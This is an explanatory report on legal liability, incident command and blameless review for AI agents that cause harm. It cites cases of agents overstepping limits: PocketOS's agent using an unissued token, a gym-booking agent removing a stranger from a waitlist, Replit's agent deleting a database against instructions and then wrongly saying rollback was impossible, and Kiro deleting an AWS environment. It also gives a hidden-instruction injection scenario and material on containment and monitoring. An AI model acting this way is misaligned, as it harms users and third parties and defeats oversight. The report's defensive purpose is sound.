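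California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. It bars these defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. In a case like PocketOS's, each company could therefore still blame the others.

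At the federal level, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken a similar view. Brinsa reports that on 25 September 2026 Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the audit trails showed that it had done what people told it to do. This goes too far as a general description of agents. PocketOS's agent broke written rules, although Brinsa notes that it never exceeded its access. People can be responsible for an agent's access even when they did not ask for what the agent did with it.

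Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests that he would not hold developers liable for everything their products do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake reviews. He thought a provider should not be liable merely because customers could misuse its product. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that consumer protection law may apply to agents' actions more easily than criminal hacking law does. In October, the Milwaukee Sun reported in *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* that the agency planned to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers.

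No Australian court has ruled on liability for AI agents, according to Mallesons. An employer there is generally not liable for an employee who goes off "on a frolic of their own", but a company may not be able to use this defence for an AI agent, which is neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements. Mallesons advises companies to assume that they will be liable for what their AI agents do.

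### How liability and duties to act affect each other

Almost all of this law concerns liability afterwards, but the prospect of a lawsuit changes what companies are willing to do during an incident.

A supplier may hesitate to help if helping looks like an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this problem by barring the use of a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence or a defect. If Railway's customers sued it in a federal court, they could not normally cite its new deletion delay as proof that the old system was defective. They might still use it for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by Railway that a delay had been impossible. The contract term on admissions gives further protection and also covers the restoration itself.

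Liability can also discourage suppliers from making promises. A host that guarantees recovery within four hours can be sued for a clear breach if recovery takes five, so it has more to fear than a host that promises nothing. Deployers may therefore get suppliers to accept firmer duties to act if they agree to limit compensation for honest failures, as long as the limit does not protect a supplier that never tried.

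Brinsa argues that a company able to reconstruct who gave an agent its instructions and access will be in a stronger legal position than one that can say only that the model behaved unexpectedly. But the same records may also be evidence that the company ignored a warning, which gives careless companies a reason to keep fewer of them. A contract should therefore specify which records each party must keep before anyone knows whose case they will damage.

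Carrying out a duty is often the best defence against a later claim. Mallesons expects courts in negligence cases to consider a deployer's precautions and how much human oversight it provided. A retailer could defend itself by showing that it had tested its approvers and set a daily limit, but not by showing only that it had named an owner on a chart.

### The gym booking and the person outside every contract

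An agent can also harm someone who has no agreement with its user or its makers. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked an AI agent to book gym classes. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It answered that it had already removed the first person on the list while testing what it could do, and that Andrew was now third.

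Andrew told the agent to reverse the change, but it couldn't. The booking system checked a user's identity before adding someone to a list but not before removing them, so the agent could delete a stranger's place but not restore it. The stranger could rejoin only at the end of the list.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts Andrew's request before the cancellation, while The Next Web, citing the ABC, puts the first cancellation before any request. The booking software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, so the story depends on Andrew's account and messages. The security researcher Florian Roth argues that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature offered. Andrew is easier to blame if his request came first, but in either case somebody still had to give the stranger their place back.

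Liability was unlikely to achieve that. Hayden Delaney, a lawyer, told the ABC that only a legal person can be liable and named four candidates: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable system. Who was liable would depend largely on what Andrew had authorised and what risks anyone could have anticipated. Settling those questions would cost far more than a place in a gym class is worth, so the stranger would be unlikely to sue even with a good case.

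By Miller's capacity principle, the booking company had to fix the error because it controlled the list. The gym also had a duty, because the stranger was presumably its customer and its staff could have asked the company to correct the list or offered the stranger a place in another class. But neither could act on an error it did not know about.

Andrew did know, and his agent had given him the identifier of the customer it removed. He owed it to that customer to pass the identifier to the gym or the booking company straight away and ask them to restore the customer's place. He should also have offered to give up the position he had gained, but that alone would not have been enough, because the customer would still have had to rejoin behind the people who had been second and third. Those two had also benefited, but innocently, so their only duty was to accept the corrected order.

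Andrew had the agent write to the booking company to report the flaw, which could protect other customers, but nobody appears to have contacted the person who lost the place.

Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers could not restore the cancelled reservation, but they could make a repeat less likely. The booking company could too, by checking who is cancelling a reservation. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, gave advice on prevention the day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, particularly those that might affect other people. It told online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly.

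OpenClaw's users have to do more of this work themselves, because no paid supplier is contracted to support them. IMDA notes that the software launched with limited security controls, and it recommends enforcing human approval through the system's settings rather than relying on written instructions. Users will also find it harder to say that they could not have expected unauthorised actions, since The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 of them in 122 test runs.

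An agent that books travel or meeting rooms could easily harm someone outside the organisation that deploys it. The deployer should act first, because it can find out which agent was involved and ask its suppliers for help, while the outsider may not know that an agent exists. Contracts usually give outsiders no rights, although English law lets the parties create them. The deployer can still protect outsiders by requiring the tool provider to restore any record that the deployer's agent wrongly changed, whoever the record belongs to. The deployer also needs a public address where people can report harm by its agents, and someone with the authority to answer.

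## Responding when an agent causes harm

A contract can oblige a supplier to respond within an hour, but somebody at the deployer still has to notice the harm, contact the supplier and decide what to do in the meantime. Incident command, a method emergency services developed to coordinate several organisations under pressure, is now a common way to handle serious software failures.

### Where incident command comes from

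In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in southern California killed 16 people and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. The fire services used different radio frequencies and different names for the same equipment, and had not settled who gave orders to whom. Federal, state and local agencies then set up a joint programme, FIRESCOPE, which developed the Incident Command System during the 1970s. Under this system, one incident commander directs the response, and each supervisor manages only a handful of people, ideally about five.

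Google and other software companies later adapted the system for outages, usually with fewer roles. The incident commander decides what to do next and keeps that job until the incident ends or someone else explicitly takes over. An operations lead directs the people working on the affected systems, and nobody changes those systems without telling the lead. A communications lead keeps managers, customers and the public informed. A scribe records what happened, what people decided, and when.

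The commander does not repair anything. Knight Capital's staff looked for the fault for 45 minutes while the router kept trading, and a commander who wasn't inspecting code might have asked much sooner whether to disconnect it. In a small company one person may have to fill several roles, as Crane largely did at PocketOS. Communications is probably the first role to hand over, because customers start calling just when the commander most needs to think. The scribe is still needed, because a company that doesn't know when a fault began and ended will struggle to work out whom it affected.

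### Roles that an agent incident adds

The agent owner should join the response because engineers can see what an agent did but may not know whether it was wrong. A $190 refund for a $200 coat may be an error or follow a policy on late deliveries, and the retailer's head of refunds would know which.

Someone also has to be able to revoke the agent's access. This person needs administrator rights in the systems that accept the agent's credentials, and should have practised revoking access. They should cancel every credential the agent could reach, since the agent at PocketOS did its damage with a token that nobody had given it. They also have to check for scheduled tasks and for other agents that the first one has started, since these may keep running after it stops.

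One person, the supplier contact, calls the named people at the model developer, agent provider and other suppliers, and keeps calling until one of them acts. Without this role, the operations lead may spend the first hour waiting in a support queue.

The last addition is a person who is free to argue for those harmed. The communications lead can't easily take on this role, because that job includes protecting the company's reputation. Customers may want to know what went wrong before the company is ready to tell them, or may want their money today when the company would prefer to wait for a full investigation.

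### How three frameworks divide the work

The standard American reference is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), describes responsibilities for senior leaders, incident handlers, lawyers, media staff and others. It advises organisations to state in their policies who may disconnect or shut down technology, and to give people the authority their tasks need. It suggests an incident lead only as something to consider. It omits detailed procedures because they change too often for a fixed document.

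*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, includes a sample RACI chart. The chart makes the incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, while an AI engineer does the work. The legal department is accountable for external communication.

In January 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), which its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) presents as a concept for organisations to develop further. AI-IRS rates systems by observability (how well people can see what the AI is doing and why) and controllability (how precisely they can limit it). A company that can control an agent but not observe it tends to shut down too much, because it can't tell which part has failed.

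| Question | NIST SP 800-61r3 | CoSAI | AI-IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | An incident lead, if the organisation appoints one | Incident commander | Chief AI and security officers lead the preparation |
| Who stops the system? | Whoever the organisation's policy names; senior leaders may decide on critical services | AI engineer, with the commander accountable and lawyers consulted | Software chooses and applies the smallest sufficient restriction |
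| What do suppliers do? | Tasks set by contract, which can include automatic containment | Secure the model and its infrastructure | Record the system's components and their history |
| Who deals with the people affected? | Designated staff, following law, contracts and set procedures | Communications staff, with the legal department accountable | Not assigned |

Under CoSAI's chart, the commander would have to find and consult a lawyer before taking the model offline, which is a weakness when an agent is still doing damage. The retailer's chart is better here because it requires no consultation before an emergency stop. CoSAI's chart also has no column for the agent's owner and no row for repairing customers' losses, although CoSAI tells organisations to adapt it.

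AI-IRS relies on what Japan AISI calls "AI as an Incident Judge", software that infers the cause of a problem and chooses which restriction to apply. In one of its invented scenarios, hidden instructions in a report lead a factory's planning agent to ship goods at night, and staff notice only after the goods have gone. One supplier replies that its model is working normally and the other that the command was unexpected, so the cause remains unclear. With AI-IRS, software blocks the order and lets the rest of the work continue. This would be very useful if it worked, but the scenario illustrates the idea without testing it. The judging software would also need an owner, because a person still has to act when it blocks the wrong thing or nothing.

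The frameworks also define incidents differently. Every example that Nelson and colleagues list involves an attacker, and CoSAI mostly covers attacks, though it has a category for "rogue" agents that take unexpected actions. AI-IRS includes any behaviour that departs from safety standards by more than an organisation or society will tolerate. This broader definition fits past experience better. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, and press reports are an uneven sample, but a company that sends only attacks to its response team would probably miss a large share of the harm. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of workshop slides, includes a plan for separate recommendations on AI misuse and malfunction.

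### The steps and their owners

Suppose one busy evening the retailer's payment company starts sending its confirmations late. The refund agent treats each missing confirmation as a failed payment and pays again under a new reference number. Nine customers a minute receive a second $80 refund. The retailer's check for duplicates misses these refunds because it compares reference numbers, and the two payments total $160, which is below the $200 limit for an order.

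The duty manager acts as incident commander. The other owners come from the retailer's existing chart.

| Step | Owner | Who does the work | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Duty manager | Fraud analysts, approvers, customer service staff | Someone who can stop the agent knows about the problem |
| Stop or restrict | Duty manager | Any approver or fraud analyst | The payment system refuses the agent's requests |
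| Preserve evidence | Agent engineer | Agent engineer, supplier contact | Copies are stored where the agent cannot change them |
| Find affected records | Customer service manager | Payments clerks | The list agrees with the payment company's records |
| Restore | Customer service manager | Payments clerks | Accounts and order histories are correct |
| Notify and compensate | Customer service manager | Customer service staff | Each affected customer has an explanation and any money due |
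| Restart | Head of refunds | Agent engineer | The agent is back at normal volume without a repeat |

Suppose a fraud analyst notices that an agent has refunded several orders twice. A message telling the agent to stop might not work, so the emergency stop should cancel its access to the payment system. The agent can still sort claims and prepare cases for people to pay. Japan AISI favours this kind of partial restriction. If the analyst can't tell which part of the agent's work went wrong, stopping everything and restoring the harmless parts later would be safer.

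CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, so that the response does not destroy evidence. That is sensible when an intruder is in a system but not yet doing damage, but here ten minutes of copying would cost the retailer $7,200 in further refunds. The engineer should cut off the agent's access first, since this does not affect the evidence. Reinstalling the agent or clearing its memory might destroy evidence, so the engineer should do neither until the copies exist.

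Those copies should include the exact model version and settings, the agent's standing instructions, the customers' requests, any documents the agent retrieved, its commands and the replies, its stored memory, and its permissions at the time. The supplier contact should ask the model developer and the payment company to suspend scheduled deletion of their own records.

The payments clerks need the payment company's records to find every affected customer, because the agent's log would list the first payment on each order as failed and the second as successful, and so would appear to show one refund per customer. The clerks should also check the hours before the analyst noticed anything, because a few late confirmations may have caused duplicates earlier in the day.

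The retailer's accounts are fairly easy to restore, but when a company has lost files, recovery depends on whether a backup works. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit was gone. The newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edit (Gil 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). TV4 denied this (Priestley 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The broadcaster blamed human error and a failed backup, and the season needs a complete re-edit (Prada 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*).

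Nobody outside the companies can tell from these reports whether an agent was involved, but a working backup would have saved the edit either way. The owner of the restore step should therefore recover some real files from the backup every few months, since a message that the backup "completed" does not prove that the files can be restored.

Nelson and colleagues treat notifying the people affected as a separate activity from speaking to the media, and the retailer should too. Its finance controller may want to take the extra $80 straight back from customers' cards. The customer service manager, speaking for the customers, should object that some of them will have spent the money and could go overdrawn. It would be better to send them a message that explains the mistake, asks for the money and offers time to repay it. Other customers whose claims are in the queue need to know about the delay.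 If the incident also triggers a legal duty to report, a lawyer should be responsible for meeting the deadline.

The head of refunds decides when to restart the agent. Late confirmations may be the payment company's fault, but they should not allow the agent to pay twice, so the payment system needs a check that compares orders and amounts. When the agent restarts, a person might approve each payment at first. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long a containment measure should last, for example a few hours or two weeks. Without an end date, the retailer's approvers may still be working through thousands of small refunds a month later.

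### What differs from ordinary software failure

Engineers usually investigate a software fault by reproducing it. This may not work with an agent, because a language model can respond differently to the same request, and the documents and systems around it may have changed since the incident. CoSAI advises keeping the model's raw outputs for this reason.

The same problem affects the decision to restart. Suppose a fault appears in one run out of 200 and the engineer thinks a new instruction has fixed it. Even if the instruction did nothing, 100 test runs would all pass about 61% of the time. The engineer would need roughly 600 clean runs to reduce that chance to 5%. A check in the payment system is easier to trust because engineers can test directly whether it blocks a second payment.

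An agent can also finish doing damage before anyone hears about it, as the one at PocketOS did. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. They recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Nelson and colleagues likewise suggest automating some containment while still letting staff act manually.

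The retailer could set its payment system to suspend the agent when more than five orders receive a second refund of the same amount within ten minutes. At nine duplicate refunds a minute, the sixth would trigger the rule after 40 seconds. Such a rule works only for faults someone has anticipated, so the retailer would still need people who can stop the agent for other reasons.

An agent's account of an incident can be false. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not roll the database back. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and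 announced that the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding data that he could recover with Replit's own tools. Like the "confession" at PocketOS, a confident statement about a backup system may not be based on anything the model has checked, so the agent need not have meant to deceive him. Responders can ask an agent what it did, and the answer may save time by suggesting where to look. But they should confirm every claim that affects the response, and should try a restore on a separate copy before accepting that the data cannot be recovered.

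### Making agents' actions traceable and reversible

The six agencies treat accountability as a separate risk. In one of their examples, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. One agent plans the task, another retrieves information and a third acts. Each has its own log, so investigators can't easily tell which decision caused the error. The agencies recommend a single audit log of everything agents send one another, and several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system records. Agents should not be able to write to those logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.

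They also tell organisations to clearly assign responsibility for errors and to define who owns the risk. They don't say which person that should be, so a company could follow the advice with only a committee or department as the owner.

The agencies want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where an error would be costly or hard to reverse. They also recommend a way to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well, which protects future customers. But if the retailer restores last week's agent, the duplicate refunds will still be in 108 people's bank accounts, or 225 people's if the retailer took longer to act. A company therefore also needs a plan for reversing what the agent did.

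Containment begins before an incident, with limits on what a single agent can reach. The agencies advise keeping high-risk agents in separate parts of a network and setting agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. More generally, they advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use agents for much riskier or more sensitive work. For them, the precautions are the useful part of the guidance, and they become more important as the tasks become riskier.

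### What advance authority to stop is worth

Every minute, the retailer's faulty agent pays out nine extra refunds of $80, a total of $720. If the fraud analyst who notices the duplicates has authority to stop the agent, they check a few orders and cut off its access 12 minutes after the fault began. If the analyst needs permission, they call the duty manager, who calls the head of refunds at home, who asks the agent engineer for an opinion. The agent stops after 25 minutes.

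| What stops the agent | Time from the first duplicate | Extra refunds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule, if the retailer had set one | 40 seconds | 6 | $480 |
| Analyst with advance authority | 12 minutes | 108 | $8,640 |
| Analyst who has to ask permission | 25 minutes | 225 | $18,000 |

Advance authority saves $9,360 in this case. The saving may be smaller because some customers would return the money, but the retailer would also have 117 fewer customers to contact. A daily spending limit would be far too slow to help, because an agent with $100,000 left to spend that day could keep paying duplicates for more than two hours.

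The analyst will sometimes stop the agent over refunds that are correct, such as two refunds on one order when a customer has returned two identical shirts. Suppose the analyst stops the agent for 40 minutes and the head of refunds finds nothing wrong. On an average day, about 150 small refunds would arrive in that time and have to wait. If three staff each spend an hour on the false alarm at $60 an hour, and 15 customers call to complain at a cost of $6 a call, the retailer loses $270.

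Stopping early would still pay for itself with 34 false alarms for each real one, even if waiting another 13 minutes would have exposed every false alarm. At $270 each, the 34 false alarms would cost $9,180. The retailer should tell its analysts this, because an analyst who expects a reprimand for a $270 mistake will ask permission first, even if the chart allows them to act without it.

How freely staff should be able to stop an agent depends on how much harm stopping it would cause. If an agent handles urgent messages from patients, a hospital might let its analysts move the work to standby staff immediately, and require a second opinion only for a complete shutdown.

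## Reviewing an incident and assigning corrective actions

The fraud analyst who stopped the refund agent knows things the logs don't contain, such as why the first few duplicates looked normal. The retailer needs this information to prevent a repeat, but an analyst who expects a reprimand for taking 12 minutes to act has a reason to leave some of it out.

### Blameless review and just culture

Many software companies deal with this problem by holding blameless reviews, also called blameless postmortems. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, its causes, the response and the follow-up actions. In a blameless postmortem, the writers identify causes without accusing any person or team of bad behaviour. They assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Google's reason for this approach is that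 people who fear punishment stop reporting problems.

Google advises teams to decide before an incident which events will require a review. Its examples include any loss of data and any failure that monitoring did not detect. The duplicate refunds would require a review because an analyst noticed them and no alarm sounded.

According to Google, the approach began in healthcare and avionics. Safety researchers use the broader term just culture, which the psychologist James Reason popularised in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Reason opposed a complete amnesty because staff would find it unfair if a company tolerated recklessness, but he wanted to protect people who made honest errors. To distinguish those errors from acts that deserve a penalty, he proposed asking whether the person intended harm, whether they knowingly broke a rule they could reasonably have followed,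 and whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If the colleague probably would have, replacing the person will not prevent a repeat.

These questions have conflicting answers for the Tempe crash. The Uber operator knew that streaming a show broke the rules, so her behaviour was not an honest error. But managers had already caught other operators on their phones, which suggests that a replacement might have been distracted too. Penalising her could be fair but do little to improve safety.

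Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, is more sceptical of such tests. In *Just Culture*, first published in 2007, he argues that people decide where the line between an honest mistake and negligence falls, rather than discovering it. They do so afterwards, usually knowing how badly things turned out, so it matters who has the power to decide. In later work, Dekker favours asking who was hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need. These questions concern remedial responsibility and, like Miller's theory, start with the people who were harmed.

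A company can combine the two approaches by protecting people from discipline for honest errors, including expensive ones, and for anything they tell the reviewers in good faith. This protection should not cover sabotage, knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, or hiding evidence. Even if the analyst is protected from discipline, they still have to help with the repair, and the retailer still owes its customers whatever it owed them before. The retailer also cannot promise how a court will treat the review.

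### Whether it works

There is fairly good evidence that protecting people who report errors leads to more reports. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their errors confidentially and without punishment. Reports to the country's air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers had evidently been keeping many problems to themselves.

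It is harder to show that the extra reports make anyone safer. Serious air accidents are too rare in one small country to reveal a difference within a few years, and the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units with more open managers had more errors on record. She suggested that their staff were more willing to talk about mistakes. Eight units are a small sample, but the problem is general. If reports about an agent double after a company adopts blameless review, the agent may be no worse than before.

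Google gives a software example in a follow-up chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*. An automated process was retiring a single rack of machines and failed partway through, so engineers ran it again. This time its list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Users noticed little, but reinstalling the machines took two days. A similar incident occurred three years later, and Google reports that changes made after the first incident greatly reduced the extent of the second. This is encouraging, but it is one company's judgement of its own work, and much else probably changed in three years.

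### From a timeline to a list of changes

The retailer's reviewers should begin with a timeline of what happened, what each person could see and what they decided. They need the scribe's notes, the agent's log and the payment company's records. They should keep later knowledge out of the timeline. Everyone now knows that the second refunds were mistakes, but the analyst saw only that some orders had two refunds, which can be legitimate. In Google's comparison of a good postmortem with a bad one, the good one circulated within a week of the incident's end, while the bad one took four months, by which time people forget details.

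The next task is to list the conditions that, if changed, would have prevented or reduced the harm. Late confirmations led to the second refunds, but no money would have been lost if the agent had checked each payment's status before trying again, or if the retailer's check for duplicates had compared more than reference numbers. No alarm alerted anyone to the sudden run of second refunds.

Looking for "the error" would probably end with one of these. In *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025), software reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein objects to Amazon Web Services (AWS) calling its review process "Correction of Error", because the name implies that incidents result from errors. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) highlights his observation that working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. The retailer's duplicate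 check, for example, had the same weakness on every quiet evening before this one. AWS's instructions are better than the name. *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* tells teams to identify contributing factors, ask why existing tests missed the problem and add a test if none exists.

The reviewers choose the changes on the list that would still work if the agent or a person made the same mistake again. Each corrective action needs an owner, a due date and a test that shows whether it is complete.

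| Condition | Corrective action | Owner | Due | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system accepted a second refund under a new reference number | Hold any second refund of the same amount on an order until a person approves it | Head of engineering | Before the agent restarts | The system holds all 50 duplicates in a trial, and an approver can release a valid one |
| The agent treated a late confirmation as a failed payment | Make the agent check the payment's status before trying again | Head of refunds | Before the agent restarts | With confirmations delayed in a test copy, the agent's duplicate rate falls below an agreed limit |
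| No alarm sounded | Suspend the agent after more than five second refunds in ten minutes | Fraud manager | Within 14 days | A simulated burst suspends the agent within a minute and alerts the analyst on duty |
| The payment company gave no warning of the delay | Agree on a warning to the duty manager when confirmations are late | Finance controller | Within 30 days | A joint exercise produces a warning within 15 minutes |

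The finance controller cannot make the payment company send a warning, but can negotiate for one and propose another supplier if negotiations fail. The other owners need to confirm that they have the staff and authority for their actions. If an owner misses a deadline, their manager should either provide more help or record a decision to accept the risk for longer. Google also warns against rewarding engineers for writing postmortems but not for completing the actions, because postmortems then pile up while the problems remain unsolved.

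### Why "be more careful" and "the model erred" are not corrective actions

If the reviewers had told analysts to watch more carefully for duplicates, nobody could have said when that action was complete. It would also have depended on people staying alert for a rare event, which Bainbridge and others showed they do badly. Google's example of a bad postmortem includes the action "make humans less error-prone". Google quotes Dan Milstein's suggestion to plan for a future in which "we're all as stupid as we are today", and advises changing systems and processes because changing human behaviour is less reliable.

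"The model erred" describes an event but doesn't establish what anyone should do about it. A deployer usually can't retrain the model, and a better model will still make some mistakes. An agent's wrong action also doesn't prove that the model is the best thing to change. *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for improving customer-service agents, recommends replaying a failed case while varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the replays don't isolate a cause, the investigators record the cause as "multi-cause or unknown".

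Suppose the retailer replays a late confirmation 100 times in a test copy of its system. With the original model and instructions, the agent requests a second payment in 95 runs. Changing only the model reduces this to 93, while adding an instruction to check the payment's status first reduces it to 4. The instructions therefore matter more than the choice of model. The payment system also has to hold any second request the agent still makes, because a 4% failure rate would produce many wrong refunds on an evening when many confirmations arrive late.

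### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on the AI agent Kiro and a 13-hour AWS outage the previous December, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent act without human intervention, and that the outages involving AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable".

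Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also argued that a role with the wrong permissions could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. The company told reporters that AI's involvement was a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

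The newspaper also said that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon called this claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The accounts of the December outage are largely compatible, because Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment and a badly configured role could have allowed it to. Amazon is right that the permission was dangerous whoever held it, but an engineer working by hand might have been much less likely to delete a live environment to fix a problem. If so, the agent made the permission more dangerous, and calling its involvement a coincidence would discourage reviewers from looking into that.

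Amazon says it introduced numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This corrective action makes sense on either account, but Amazon has not published who owns it, when it took effect or how anyone tested it. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*, a weaker source, adds that Kiro had inherited an engineer's excessive permissions, which let it avoid the usual approval by several people. If that is correct, AWS already had a rule requiring approval from more than one person, and the new rule will help only if software enforces it against agents too. A full review would also need to explain why recovery took so long, which neither account does.

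A similar argument followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the review meeting. CNBC reported that a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one incident involved AI. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the error spread too far. Amazon updated its internal guidance afterwards. Here too, "user error" explains little by itself.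 Amazon needed to make someone responsible for keeping the wiki current and to limit how far one mistake could spread through its systems.

### Why reviewers may settle on the person

Amazon had a commercial reason to defend its product, but people with nothing to gain may also lean towards blaming the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a team at a lender, made up of either two people or one person and an AI system, that had made a mistake in processing loans. In some versions the team had discriminated against applicants, while in the mildest it had put the wrong file numbers on applications. The story didn't indicate which team member was at fault. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two, with 100 meaning that the person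 was entirely responsible.

In every experiment, participants assigned the person more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. The difference was 7 points in the first experiment (an average of 48, up from 41) and 13 or 14 points in the second, for which the paper gives two slightly different averages. It appeared both when participants judged somebody else and when they imagined themselves in the team, and it was about as large for the filing error as for serious harm.

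Nyilasy and colleagues think perceived autonomy explains part of this effect. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions than a human colleague, so the person seemed to be the one who could have acted differently. Statistically, this perception accounted for a little under half of the effect in the second experiment. Beliefs about the AI's mental abilities and feelings of being threatened by it did not explain the effect. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it independently, so the result does not establish that it caused the effect.

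All four experiments used imagined lending decisions, so participants had no career, colleague or customer at stake. The researchers also did not preregister the experiments by publicly committing to their methods and analyses beforehand. The researchers treat an even split as the right answer when nothing points to either party, but it might be reasonable to assume that an employee can overrule an AI system. That assumption would often be wrong at work, where the employee may have 84 seconds per case, as the retailer's approvers do.

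The sliders also left out the lender's managers and the AI's supplier. Reviewers can easily make the same omission if they ask whether "the agent or the operator" was at fault, and so turn the operator into a moral crumple zone. They should list the conditions before discussing anyone's conduct, and record what the operator could actually see and overrule. Reading the timeline with "a colleague" in place of "the agent" may also help. If the operator's behaviour then seems much more reasonable, reviewers should look for a fact that justifies the difference.

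### Software that looks for the failing step

When several agents pass work to one another, finding where a failure began can mean reading hundreds of steps, so researchers are trying to automate the search. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When, and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The decisive step is roughly the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method they tested identified the responsible agent about half the time and the decisive step about one time in seven.

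Newer methods trace how information passes from step to step. The table gives the best results that *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) report for their own methods.

| Study | Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
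| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When Pro, text only | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | LongRCA, averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

This is rapid progress, but the scores depend heavily on the test. In Who&When Pro, researchers insert a known error into a run, so the cause is clearer than in most real failures. LongRCA's long records are probably closer to a day of office work, and the method identified the wrong step three times out of four on that test.

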